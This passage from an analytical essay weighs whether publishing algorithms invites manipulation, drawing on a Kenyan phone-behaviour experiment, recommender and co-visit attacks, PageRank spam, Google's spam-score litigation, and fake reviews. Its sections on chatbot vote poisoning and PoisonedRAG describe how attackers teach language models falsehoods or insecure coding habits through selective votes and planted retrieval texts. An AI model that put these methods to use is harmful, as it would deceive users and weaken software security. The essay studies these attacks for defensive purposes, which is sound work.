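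Participants who saw the formula used it. In the income challenge, they made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts than in weeks without incentives, although both estimates are imprecise. Across all the challenges, 75% of their measured changes in behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded. Among people who knew only the goal, the figure was 39%, below the 50% expected by chance. They knew that the app was judging them and had money at stake, but they mostly guessed wrong about which behaviour it rewarded.

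The researchers measured accuracy as the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their actual traits. The averages across all traits are based on about 1,340 person-weeks without the formula and 2,540 with it.

| | Error with the rule secret | Error with the rule disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Gaming-aware rule | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

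Björkegren and colleagues report a 9.3% loss for the gaming-aware rule because they compare its error when disclosed with the error of the secret standard rule. That is the right comparison for an operator that keeps a standard rule secret and is considering switching to a gaming-aware rule and disclosing it. Comparing the gaming-aware rule's own error before and after people learn it isolates the effect of disclosure and gives a loss of 11%. By either measure, disclosure did roughly half as much damage, or less, when the rule allowed for gaming. The margins of error are wide. The standard rule's 23% loss could plausibly be anything from 11% to 35%, and the 9.3% anything from 1% to 18%.

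The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. The July 2023 revision of *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* put the losses at 17% for the standard rule and 6% for the gaming-aware one. An online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeats the errors from the 2025 version. The ranking of the two rules has stayed the same, so it deserves more trust than either percentage.

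### How to read the 23%

The rules were weak even before anyone gamed them. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, so an app that ignored behaviour and paid everyone the same amount would have had only 1% or 2% more error for those traits. Disclosing the standard income rule raised its error by 3.6%, making it worse than a flat payment, though that estimate is based on only 75 person-weeks without the formula and 90 with it. Disclosure can have this effect even on a rule with little accuracy to lose, because gaming also adds noise.

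The choice of traits probably inflates the 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report in their appendix that they favoured traits for which the standard and gaming-aware rules clearly differed, and they acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are sensitive to manipulation. The loss from transparency might well be smaller for a randomly chosen rule.

Another check in the appendix leaves out people whom the app had earlier paid for one of the behaviours in the rule, since they might have had practice. Among the rest, the standard rule had an error of $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure appeared to help. The disclosed figure is almost the same as in the full sample, while the secret one is far higher and very imprecise, so the difference looks more like noise than a real benefit. Still, the 23% would be more convincing if this check had supported it.

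Comparing the model's predictions with the results is more useful to an operator. The team calculated the predictions for the main test after the experiment, largely from the first 19 weeks of data. The model predicted that disclosing the gaming-aware rule would cost 9.8%, close to the 9.3% that the same comparison gave in practice. It was much too pessimistic about the standard rule, which had no protection against gaming. It predicted that the error would more than double, to $7.78, but the error rose only to $4.64.

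The researchers asked 171 other people, 13 of them experts in fields such as development economics and machine learning, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for particular behaviours. They made a similar mistake, generally expecting faking to be easier than it was. If operators share this bias, they will overestimate what they lose by publishing a rule. They could check by running small paid trials like those the team ran in its first 19 weeks.

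Two common alternatives to a gaming-aware rule did worse in simulations based on the Kenyan data. The first, dropping every feature that people can easily fake, loses some of the best predictors, such as average battery level. The second, repeatedly retraining a standard rule on gamed data, came close to the gaming-aware rule after about four rounds but then got worse. When predicting intelligence, the retrained rule ended up less accurate than if it had never been retrained.

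### What the participants were not free to do

Everyone in the Kenya experiment who faced one of these challenges was invited to game it and offered cash for succeeding, so the experiment measures the information effect but not the attention effect. On an ordinary lending app, most borrowers would never read a published formula, while a few, like the man with 30 SIM cards, would study it closely.

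Some features of the design made disclosure more damaging than it would normally be. The study provided a calculator, which companies that explain their algorithms rarely do. The researchers also limited each rule to three behaviours so that people could read it on a cheap phone, whereas a commercial score may combine hundreds. Someone who knows all of those weights may find few behaviours worth changing.

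Other features worked in the opposite direction. Participants had less than a week to earn rewards of a few dollars, and they had no organised way to cooperate. Incoming calls were more than twice as hard to fake as outgoing ones, but two participants who agreed to ring each other could have removed that difference. One respondent in the prediction survey suggested something similar, saying he would phone a friend and leave the line open all day.

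The rules also had to stay secret for only a short time. The swindler needed months to work out his lender's rule, so the advantage of secrecy measured in the experiment would probably shrink in a service that kept the same rule for years. In the researchers' model, uncertainty about the weights doesn't reduce gaming on average if people don't mind risk and their guesses are right on average. The Kenyan participants' guesses were far from right, but the participants had little chance to improve them.

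The app did not learn from the manipulated calls and texts, so none of this was data poisoning, and a participant could change only his own payment.

### Recommenders and fake users

In a recommender system, false data does change what other people see. Lam and Riedl studied this with a large set of film ratings in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004). The recommenders they attacked rely on similarity. One common design finds people whose past ratings resemble a user's and predicts that the user will like what those people liked. A fake user who resembles many real ones and gives a film top marks will therefore make the system more likely to recommend that film to them.

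Lam and Riedl list the knowledge an attack requires as one of its basic properties, and count the work of acquiring it as part of the effort of the attack. Their attacker can't see individual ratings but can find out broad statistics. In the simplest attack, each fake user rates films at random around an average of 3.6. A slightly better informed attacker could rate each film near its own average, which many sites display. To learn more than this, he would have to copy large numbers of individual reviews. That takes time, and a site can obstruct it by blocking automated visitors.

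Knowing a general fact about how recommenders work helped Lam and Riedl design their attack, and they needed no secret parameters. Researchers had noticed that an earlier attack did poorly against well-tuned recommenders, because these give less weight to the similarity between users who have rated few films in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender gives full weight to a match based on 50 shared ratings and proportionally less below that. A fake user who shares only 10 ratings with someone then counts for a fifth as much, and the attacker needs roughly five times as many accounts. Lam and Riedl knew about this discount, so they made every fake user rate every film. Rating every film is conspicuous, though, and they made no attempt to avoid detection.

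The researchers varied the number of fake users from 25 to 100 and tested whether the outcome depended on the algorithm and the film. They expected films with few ratings to be the easiest to manipulate. If they are right, a site gives attackers useful information by showing how many ratings each film has.

Much of the later research gave the attacker too much information to show the effect of disclosure. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) criticises most earlier work for assuming that attackers have perfect knowledge. That assumption is reasonable for estimating worst-case damage, but it can't show how much the damage increases when an operator publishes something. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, by Fang, Yang and colleagues, divides existing attacks into those that ignore the algorithm and those built for a particular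 one. Only the second kind requires the attacker to know the operator's design.

### Three levels of knowledge about co-visits

Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, sorted attackers by how much they knew. They studied "people who viewed this also viewed" recommendations. The site counts how often people visit two items in the same session, and next to each item lists those most strongly linked to it. An attacker can write a script that repeatedly visits his own item together with popular ones.

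Their best-informed attacker has the site's entire table of joint visits and knows the minimum popularity an item needs before the site will recommend it. This attacker might be an insider or have bought the data from one. An attacker with medium knowledge sees only the recommendation lists and each video's view count, as a visitor to YouTube could. An attacker with low knowledge sees the lists but no view counts, as on eBay and Amazon.

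An attacker who knows how a system scores videos can calculate how many fake views he needs. YouTube's engineers had published a formula that scored the link between two videos as the number of joint views divided by the product of their separate view counts. Suppose a spammer wants his video, which has 900 views, to appear in the list next to a hit. It has to outscore the last video on that list, and suppose 10% of that video's views were joint views with the hit. The hit's own view count affects both scores equally, so it can be ignored. After m fake joint views, the figure for the spammer's video is m/(900 + m), which exceeds 10% once m is above 100.

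The best-informed attacker can look up that the last-placed video shares 10% of its views with the hit, so he stops at 101 fake views. An attacker with medium knowledge knows how many views the last-placed video has, but not what share of them it has in common with the hit. If he guesses 5%, he stops at 48 fake views and gets nothing. If he guesses 20%, he makes 226 and wastes more than half of them. Since sites limit how many fake visits one attacker can make, these mistakes reduce the number of lists he can reach.

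But the attacker can also keep going until his video shows up, because the list is public. Without the full table, he takes longer and wastes some visits, but this may not stop him. He can also estimate the missing numbers from what the site shows and plan as if he had the table. Disclosing it therefore helps him less than a comparison between a perfectly informed attacker and a helpless one would suggest.

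The attacks worked on real sites. Using one ordinary computer, Yang and colleagues promoted 20 YouTube videos within three weeks, and each appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average. They also report that eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn were vulnerable. They had an official description of YouTube's recommender, but inferred eBay's method from the wording the site showed its customers. These sites differ in too many ways for a fair comparison of secrecy and openness, but hiding the formula clearly didn't make eBay safe.

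One defence they tested comes closer to a controlled comparison. A site can replace exact view counts with ranges, so a video with 3,827 views shows "3,500+" or "2,000+". In tests on synthetic data, this made the attacks considerably less effective. Viewers lose almost nothing, since hardly anyone chooses a video because it has 3,827 views rather than 3,500. This suggests that operators should worry less about publishing the general formula and more about publishing exact, up-to-date numbers for every item, which attackers use to plan but which have little to do with accountability.

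### When many devices train one model

Knowing the operator's method can matter more when outsiders contribute directly to a model's training. In federated learning, a company trains one model on many people's devices without collecting their raw data. Each device calculates an update that would make the model fit its owner's data better and sends it to a server, which combines the updates. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send false updates.

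Suppose seven honest phones propose changing one number in the model by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Their average is 4. An attacker with two more phones wants the result to be as low as possible. If he knows that the server simply averages all the proposals, he can send −100 from both phones, which brings the result down to about −19. If he doesn't know how the server combines proposals, he may fear that it throws out extreme values. He can then send the lowest value that looks normal, which he can judge from what his own phones would propose without tampering. If he sends 1 from both phones, the average falls to about 3.3.

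If the server discards everything below 0 or above 8 before averaging, a reckless attacker who sends −100 achieves nothing. A cautious attacker who doesn't know the limits still brings the average to 3.3, and one who knows them sends 0 twice and brings it to 3.1. Compared with cautious guessing, knowing the method moved the average over 22 points further on the undefended server but only 0.2 further on the defended one. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the one in Kenya, where people who learned the rule did less damage when it accounted for manipulation. An operator's fear of publishing its method may be a sign that the method is weak.

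### One user with prompts and votes

Hillel and colleagues gave their simulated attacker less access than any of these. He could only send prompts and vote on answers, as an ordinary chatbot user can. He couldn't write the answers himself, so he had to get the model to produce the falsehood he wanted to spread. He asked it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then used his votes to reward the false one.

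In a simple model of training on votes, selective approval has the largest expected effect per attempt when the model already gives the false answer half the time. Let p be the probability that the model gives the false answer to the attacker's prompt. The attacker can only approve answers he receives, so a proportion p of his attempts are useful. Each approving vote makes the answer more likely by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain can't become much more so. The expected effect of an attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half, about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, and zero when the model never or always gives the false answer.

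Asking the model to choose at random puts p close to one half without any access to the model's internals. In the tests, a version of the open model Qwen gave the false answer 47% of the time, GPT-5 43%, and Zephyr, the small open model that the team used for most of its training experiments, 68%.

What the model learns from this artificial exercise must then carry over to ordinary questions. To test this, the researchers invented an animal and trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of normal feedback. The share of multiple-choice questions in which the model chose the false answer, that the animal exists, rose from 5% before training to 51% afterwards. It was 65% when the attacker also added the ordinary question to the end of his prompt to associate the approved answer with it. An attacker who could write directly into the training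 data reached 97%.

Each question had only two options, so 51% is about what a model would score by guessing. The attack may have made the model stop treating the animal as fictional without making it treat the animal as real. The result for fake financial news is stronger evidence that an attack can teach a model a falsehood, because the model chose the false headline in 34% of questions before the attack and 81% after it.

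For fake news, about 100 poisoned votes were enough for a clear effect. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 of them with 10,000 ordinary votes, the model still chose the falsehood 73% of the time. They think this is because the poisoned votes all push in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them. Others have similarly found that about 250 planted documents were enough to affect models of very different sizes. A chatbot company therefore can't assume that votes from millions of honest users will cancel the effect of one dishonest user's votes.

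It can, however, choose which votes to use. If it trains on a random 1% of them, an attacker needs around 10,000 votes to get 100 into the training data, and one person could hardly cast that many by hand without being noticed. An attacker who knows the sampling rate can work out how many accounts he needs, but most members of the public don't need to know it.

### When the model resisted

The attack was much less successful when the researchers asked open questions, as real users do. With up to 5,000 rated answers, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 rated answers, it produced the falsehood 16% of the time, but half of those rated answers came from the attacker, a larger share of a company's feedback than any ordinary user could expect to supply.

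Insecure code was the exception. The attacker voted for programs that skipped a standard check on whether a website is genuine. When 200 of 2,000 votes were poisoned, Zephyr left out the check in 60% of its answers to open programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. Zephyr could already write insecure code, so the votes only had to make it favor such code. This may also help explain why votes could make ChatGPT more flattering in April 2025, since it could presumably flatter already.

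The training method also made a large difference. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from separate approvals and disapprovals. When the researchers switched to one that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effect fell to 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open ones. They take this as confirmation that the weakness isn't specific to one method, which may be true. But the attack was so much weaker with the second method that the choice of method looks like an important defence, and one that an operator wouldn't have to keep secret.

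The attacker in these experiments needed to know little more than that the company trains on votes. He didn't use the weight of each vote, the date of the next update or the model's internals, so keeping those details secret would not have stopped him. The company might have stopped him by hiding that it trains on votes, but users can infer that from the thumbs-up button.

It is less clear whether the attack would work on a commercial chatbot. The two models the researchers trained were small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and the researchers assembled the votes themselves instead of sending them through a live service. Companies may remove repetitive prompts or suspicious voters before training, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test such safeguards. They tested GPT-5 only to see whether it would make the random choice, and did not train it on the results.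 A larger model's knowledge might be harder to change, or the model might learn more from each vote.

### What each design varied

| Experiment | Who acted | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Björkegren and colleagues | Paid participants in Kenya | Whether people saw the rule, and whether the rule allowed for gaming |
| Lam and Riedl | Simulated fake users | The number of fake users, the algorithm and the target film |
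| Yang and colleagues | Scripts on simulated and real sites | How much the attacker knew about the site's data |
| Hillel and colleagues | A simulated voter | Access to the training data, the number of poisoned votes and the training method |

Only the Kenya experiment randomised disclosure among real people, so its results include their mistakes. Participants had the formula and a calculator, yet about a quarter of the measured changes in their behaviour went the wrong way. Simulated attackers don't misread documentation or lose interest. If a simulation shows that knowing something makes an attack twice as effective, publishing it will probably help real attackers by less than that, at least until someone turns the method into a tool that others can use without understanding it.

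The vote experiment varied the attacker's access and resources but not his knowledge. It therefore shows that an attacker can succeed with very little knowledge, but not how much more he could do with a full description of the training process. Researchers could measure this by giving volunteers accounts on a test chatbot that learns from votes and telling a random half how it samples votes and which training method it uses. They would then count how many votes each group needs to change an answer.

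## Search engines and the case for keeping ranking signals secret

Search engines learned from the public's behaviour long before chatbots did, and people have tried to manipulate them for just as long. Google has at various times published how a ranking signal works, made each page's score on it public, withdrawn those scores, and lost control of internal documents. These episodes help show which kinds of disclosure do the most damage, though they are not controlled experiments.

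### Links as votes

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, described a new search engine called Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. Older engines relied mainly on the words on a page, which its owner could repeat at will. Google also used PageRank, which scores a page by counting each link to it as a vote. Votes from high-scoring pages count for more, and a page that links to several others splits its vote among them.

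With the paper's usual setting, every page starts with 0.15. It then receives 85% of the score of each page that links to it, divided by the number of links on that page. Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Their scores must satisfy three equations:

- A = 0.15 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.15 + 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.15 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

The solution is about 1.16 for A, 0.64 for B and 1.19 for C. A scores almost as high as C, despite having only one incoming link, because that link comes from C, the top page.

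Page, Brin and two colleagues considered manipulation in a companion paper. They expected some people to buy links from important sites, but thought the expense would keep this under control. They were too optimistic, partly because spammers could build link farms, which are large groups of pages that exist only to link to a page someone wants to promote. Under the published formula, a new page that nobody links to still has a score of 0.15, and it passes on 0.1275 if it links to only one other page. A hundred such pages raise their target's score from 0.15 to 12.9.

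A spammer who has studied the formula can do much better with the same 100 pages. If the target links back to all of them, they return most of the score it sends them, and it ends up with about 46.5. Knowing the formula therefore lets the spammer raise the target's score by a factor of 3.6 in this example, although a spammer who tried different layouts might have found the same trick.

Google could remove the weakness without hiding the formula. An exhibit from the US antitrust case against the company describes today's PageRank as a measure of distance from "a known good source". In a simple version of that idea, only pages on a trusted list receive a starting score. A farm of a million pages then has no score to pass on unless a page with a score links to it. Like the influence limiter, this defence doesn't depend on attackers not knowing how it works.

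If a newspaper's page has a score of 40 and contains 100 links, each link adds 0.34 to the score of the page it points to. A spammer now has good reason to pay for such a link, or to break into the newspaper's site and insert one.

### A price tag on every page

In December 2000 Google released a browser toolbar that showed a version of PageRank, on a scale from 0 to 10, for the page the user was visiting. Honest users could treat the score as a rough sign of a page's reputation, but link sellers used it to set prices. In 2002 an Oklahoma company called SearchKing set up a network that placed paid links and based its fees partly on the score of the site that carried them. Google cut SearchKing's own score, and the company sued. A federal court dismissed the case in 2003, ruling that the scores were opinions protected by the First Amendment.

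Spammers learned from the PageRank papers that links counted and how to arrange them. The toolbar showed them what a particular link was worth, and later whether buying it had worked. That information made a market in links much easier to run. Suppose half the links on sale are worth $100 to a buyer and the rest are worthless. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $50 for one, so a reputable site that wants $70 won't sell. Once buyers can look up the site's score, they will pay the $70.

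Publishing the method also did more good than publishing the scores. Researchers could study PageRank and propose defences, and site owners could understand roughly why their sites ranked where they did. Most searchers had little use for the score in the toolbar, since the order of the results already reflected it. Yang and colleagues' experiments with exact view counts supported the same conclusion.

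Google stopped updating its public PageRank score in 2013 and removed it in 2016. By then companies such as Moz and Ahrefs were crawling the web and publishing their own estimates of each site's authority, which link sellers could quote. Links are public, so anyone with enough computers can count them. Withdrawing the score probably made link prices less accurate, but it didn't stop people from selling links.

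Spammers could also learn from Google's penalties. In 2012 Google's Penguin update began demoting sites that had benefited from manipulated links, which gave unscrupulous businesses a reason to buy bad links to their competitors' sites. Google responded with a tool that let site owners disown links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to generally ignore manipulated links instead of demoting the whole site. Swire's reasoning supports this kind of quiet rejection, because a customer who paid for links that have no effect can't easily tell whether Google detected them or they were too weak to matter.

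### Clicks

Google also learns from what people do with its results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes used as a trial exhibit, describes a signal called Navboost. Navboost records how often users clicked a given page after a given search over the latest 13 months, broken down by location and device type.

Clicks are a poor measure of a result's quality even when nobody is manipulating them, because people tend to click on whatever comes first. According to the notes, one early signal compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked on it, and so reinforced the existing order. An engineer then corrected it for position. Suppose the first result typically gets 30 clicks per 100 searches and the second gets 10. A second result that gets 15 is doing better than expected for its position, while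 a first result that gets 28 is doing worse.

Dishonest clicks are harder to correct for. Nayak said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, partly because people can easily manipulate them. Manipulation is easier when the search is rare. If people look for a plumber in a small town 10 times a day, Google sees about 4,000 such searches in 13 months, and a few thousand fake ones could have a large effect if it counted them all equally. The same number would have little effect on results for a celebrity. Knowing about the 13-month window might persuade an attacker to spread his clicks over a longer period, but he could also learn to do this by watching how his site's ranking changes.

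Google's representatives had for years played down the role of clicks in ranking, but people were testing it long before the trial. In 2014 the search marketer Rand Fishkin asked his Twitter followers to search for a phrase and click on his page. With a couple of hundred responses, the page rose from seventh place to first within hours. He had no control group, so something else might have moved the page. Still, outsiders suspected that clicks mattered and looked for a way to exploit them despite Google's secrecy.

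Google does publicise some signals when it wants site owners to respond. According to the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, as smartphones spread, Google told developers it would rank mobile-friendly sites highly in searches from phones. The obvious way to benefit was to build a site that worked on a phone, which was what Google and its users wanted. This resembles the hiring model in which applicants respond to disclosure by getting an education.

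### What Google has to share

A judge found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely through contracts that made it the default on browsers and phones. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ordered Google to give certain rivals data to help them build a search index, the database of pages a search engine draws results from. For each page in its web index, Google must provide an identifier, the address, a note of any duplicates, the dates Google first saw and last crawled it, a marker for device type, and a spam score.

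The government had asked for much more, including measures of quality and popularity, regular updates, and any other important ranking signal a technical committee might choose. The judge, Amit Mehta, refused. He reasoned that Google's quality measures came mostly from its own engineering, not from the user data it had gained unfairly. The popularity measure seemed to use visits recorded by the Chrome browser, but he had too little evidence to order its release. Each qualifying rival will get the remaining data only once.

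Mehta still ordered Google to share the spam score because it would save rivals from crawling worthless pages. Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, testified that his company would immediately use it to decide which sites to prioritise. But Mehta conceded in a footnote that the evidence didn't establish how much the spam score relied on user data either, so his reasons for withholding the popularity measure might also have supported withholding the spam score.

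### Reid's argument for obscurity

In January 2026 Google asked the judge to suspend the data sharing while it appealed, and submitted an affidavit from Elizabeth Reid, its head of Search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes the main passages. Reid wrote that "fighting spam depends on obscurity", because a signal loses its value once outsiders know about it. She was concerned that someone would steal or leak the scores after Google gave them to rivals, which she considered realistic because the data is so valuable. She did not accuse the rivals of planning to help spammers.

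She gives the example of spammers, who often buy or hack legitimate sites and replace their content. With Google's spam scores, they could choose the pages that Google considers least risky. They wouldn't need to understand how Google calculates the scores, any more than a link buyer had to understand PageRank to read the toolbar.

How much the leaked scores would help a spammer depends on what he can already find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he has found 1,000 vulnerable sites, that Google trusts 500 of them, and that he has time to break into 100. If he chooses at random, he gets about 50 useful sites, and with the leaked scores he gets 100. But even without the leak, he could choose sites that rank well for ordinary searches, or use the spam score that Moz sells, which is based on features shared by sites that Google has penalised. If those methods got him 80 useful sites,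 the leak would add only 20.

A stronger argument for Reid's position is that a list of pages with their spam scores is also a set of training examples. A spammer could train a model to predict the score from a page's text and links, then test new spam against the model until something passed. These tests would not alert Google, and the model would remain useful until Google substantially changed its detector. Nayak's call notes make this more plausible, since he said that a few hundred pairs of searches and results would be enough to approximate certain Google signals.

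However, the shared list covers only pages that Google has admitted to its index, which Reid's affidavit described as a small, curated part of what Google crawls. A model trained on the list would therefore have few examples of the most obvious spam. It would probably be better at separating respectable pages from doubtful ones than at identifying exactly where Google draws the line for exclusion.

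### The replies

Public Knowledge (2026), an advocacy group that supports the data sharing, answered Reid in a brief to the court. It argued that Google constantly updates the scores as spammers invent new techniques, so an old set is not a permanent guide to evading detection.

This answer works well when a spammer wants to know how Google rates his own pages, since those ratings can change by the next crawl. It is weaker in the hacked-site example. A school or local charity that Google trusts today will probably still be trusted in six months, so a hacker could find it using an old list. But Google can rescore the page once its content changes, so the hacker may have only a short time to profit. Google warns in its public spam policies that hackers may instead add hidden links or text that owners struggle to notice, which could last longer.

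Rivals may also hold different snapshots, because each receives its copy around the time it qualifies. Someone who obtained two copies made a year apart could see which pages Google had reassessed in between. More recipients also make a leak more likely. If each of five rivals had an independent 5% chance of leaking the data in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23%.

Public Knowledge points out that the order requires recipients to meet security standards and accept regular audits. Sharing data on those terms is closer to audit access than to publication, and very different from showing a score in everyone's browser. Google also agreed in a 2010 contract to share comparable index data with Yahoo Japan. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited that contract to show that the order would reveal little proprietary information, but did not examine whether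 the contract had led to more spam. Sharing data with one trusted commercial partner is also less risky than sharing it with several competitors, but Google would be well placed to report it if the contract had damaged its defences.

The court's ruling came four months before the affidavit, and its discussion of the index covers how spam scores would help honest rivals but not what spammers might do with them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in October, could have responded to Reid, but its section on data sharing defends the order on competition grounds and does not discuss spam. The government argues that the order is a reasonable way to undo the effects of Google's conduct, that Google will be paid for its costs, and that Google doesn't have to hand over data that is mainly the product of its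 own engineering.

Google has a large commercial interest in the outcome. Reid's affidavit also objects that the data would give competitors an unfair advantage, and any restriction that keeps spam scores from thieves would also keep them from DuckDuckGo and OpenAI. Swire expected monopolies to be too secretive. Public Knowledge cites a trial finding that revenue fell by less than 1% when Google deliberately made its results much worse in a 2020 internal study. A company in that position may lose less from spam than its users do, and more from a strong rival. This doesn't refute Reid's example, but it is a reason to ask Google for measurements rather than accept its judgment.

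The appeal may never settle the question. In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the order because the licence terms, safeguards and recipients were still undecided, so nobody could yet assess the harm. Google may ask again, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that in October Google urged the appeals court to throw out the monopoly verdict. If it succeeds, the data-sharing requirement would presumably be thrown out too. The government has cross-appealed for tougher measures. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for oral argument as soon as December 9.

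### Spam under secrecy

Google has always kept its detection methods secret, and spam has often succeeded anyway. In February 2011 *The New York Times* reported that the retailer J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding". Someone had placed thousands of links to its site on unrelated pages. J.C. Penney denied involvement. Google's secret methods had not stopped the manipulation, but Google demoted the site within days of hearing from the newspaper.

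Around the same time, Google was struggling with content farms, sites that mass-produced nearly useless articles to show advertisements. As Nayak explained in the call, Google judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it, and its engineers had to develop new signals to promote better content. The farms' owners could learn what ranked well without a leaked document, by publishing thousands of articles, seeing which ones attracted visitors from Google, and writing more like them.

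*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews over a year. The pages near the top were more heavily optimised for search engines than the average review page, and more likely to earn commission on the products they recommended. Search engine updates removed some spam, but the improvement tended to be temporary.

These cases show that secrecy is not enough on its own, but it may still help. Google might have had far more spam if it had published its detectors. Spammers get results from trial and error, but each trial takes time and sometimes loses them a website, and secrecy increases the number of trials they need.

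### The 2024 leak and the trial

A better test would compare spam before and after a secret came out. In May 2024 Fishkin and another search specialist, Mike King, publicised about 2,500 pages of internal Google documentation, which had apparently become public by mistake that March. The pages described more than 14,000 attributes that Google could store about pages, sites, links and clicks. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from outdated or incomplete information.

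The leak was valuable for accountability because it suggested that Google recorded clicks in detail and collected data from Chrome, after years of public statements that had led site owners to believe otherwise. It was less useful to spammers than its size suggests, because it contained no weights and didn't show which attributes Google still used for ranking. In the terms of the Kenya experiment, readers had seen a list of behaviours that might matter, but not the formula or the calculator.

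Further details came out in the antitrust case. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) collected posts that the consultant Marie Haynes wrote the day after the remedies ruling, highlighting its passages on spam scores, PageRank and click data. One post suggested that a site Google wasn't crawling might have a poor spam score. Search Engine Roundtable cautioned that a statement in a court document doesn't prove that Google uses a signal today. The posts show that search marketers notice such disclosures almost immediately, but they don't show that spammers gained from them.

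Only a measurement of spam could show a gain. Neither the passages that Search Engine Roundtable quotes from Reid's affidavit nor Public Knowledge's reply gives any figure for spam before and after the leak or the trial. That is a notable gap in Reid's case, since Google has the crawling records, the detection logs and a strong reason to report an increase, but it doesn't prove that spam stayed the same.

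A simple count of spam before and after the leak would not isolate the leak's effect. Google reported finding 25 billion spam pages a day in 2019 and 40 billion in 2020, but a rise like that can reflect better detection as well as more spam. In March 2024, shortly before the leak became widely known, Google also changed its ranking and introduced new rules against mass-produced content, while cheap AI-written text was spreading across the web. It would be more informative to have people judge a fixed sample of search results from each month, and to check whether spammers had moved towards clicks and the other signals that the documents describe. European law already exempts some ranking details from disclosure on the assumption that they would enable manipulation, so such a measurement would be useful beyond the Google case.

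### From search results to AI answers

Chatbots now look up web pages before answering many questions, so someone who manipulates search results can also manipulate what a chatbot tells people. According to the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, Google's Gemini app can base its answers on a system called FastSearch, which relies on a model that compares the meaning of a question with that of each page. The exhibit describes the model as very fast and good on common searches, but sometimes poor on rare ones. The remedies ruling says the same model improved Google's answers to rare searches. Both may be true if the older methods handled rare searches even worse.

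Planted pages have the least competition on rare questions. Thomas Germain did not need to know link scores, spam scores or other secret ranking signals for his hot-dog page to work in February 2026, because hardly anyone else had written about the subject. His page worked through retrieval, whereas Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers, targets training.

A page about a real product faces more competition, but it can earn money. The Chinese trade in planted content exposed in March 2026 suggests that businesses will pay for a favourable mention in an AI answer. In June, researchers at Cornell drew attention to planted comments. A comment on an established forum can benefit from the forum's reputation, much as a hacked page benefits from its owner's, but the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. Both pages and comments can affect an answer through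 retrieval as soon as a search system has indexed them, without any change to the model.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how much inside knowledge helps with this kind of attack. They gave a language model a database of millions of texts to consult, then chose a set of questions and a false answer to each. For each question they added five texts to the database, written both to be retrieved and to support the false answer. The model gave that answer about 90% of the time. Some simulated attackers could inspect the retrieval model and tune their texts to it. Others, who could not, put the question itself at the start of each text and did about as well.

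The information effect was therefore close to zero, but the retrieval system had few defences to learn about. It selected texts by how closely they matched the question, regardless of who wrote them. A web search engine also uses links, reputation and signs of spam, which makes it harder to plant a page on a popular subject. An attacker might gain more from knowing how such an engine ranks pages.

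Listing the web pages behind a chatbot's answer is another kind of disclosure. Readers need the list to check the answer, but someone planting content can use it much as link sellers used the toolbar. He can see which sites the chatbot relies on for a given question and, a day later, whether his own page is among them. Removing the list would hurt honest readers more than it would hurt him, because he could still ask the question again and see whether his claim appeared in the answer.

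## Fake reviews on sites that hide their filters

Fake reviews are a useful test of secrecy because sites such as Amazon and Yelp don't reveal how they detect fakes, although anyone can see that products with more stars and more reviews sell better. If hiding the detection rules were enough to stop manipulation, bought reviews should be rare and unprofitable on these sites.

### What a bought review is worth

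A bought review raises a product's rating and its number of reviews, which makes shoppers more willing to buy it. The higher rating and review count probably also move the product up Amazon's search results, so more people see it. Some of the new customers then leave reviews of their own.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) calculates how many extra sales a seller needs to profit from buying fake reviews. The seller usually asks a stranger to buy the product and post a five-star review, then refunds the price through PayPal. Amazon passes most of the price back to the seller, so the review costs the seller the production of one item plus Amazon and PayPal fees and taxes.

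Let P be the product's price and λ the share of that price left after production costs. With average US sales tax, PayPal's fee and an Amazon commission of 8%, each fake review costs the seller P(1.175 − λ), and each extra genuine sale earns P(λ − 0.08). The seller breaks even if each fake review brings in (1.175 − λ)/(λ − 0.08) extra sales.

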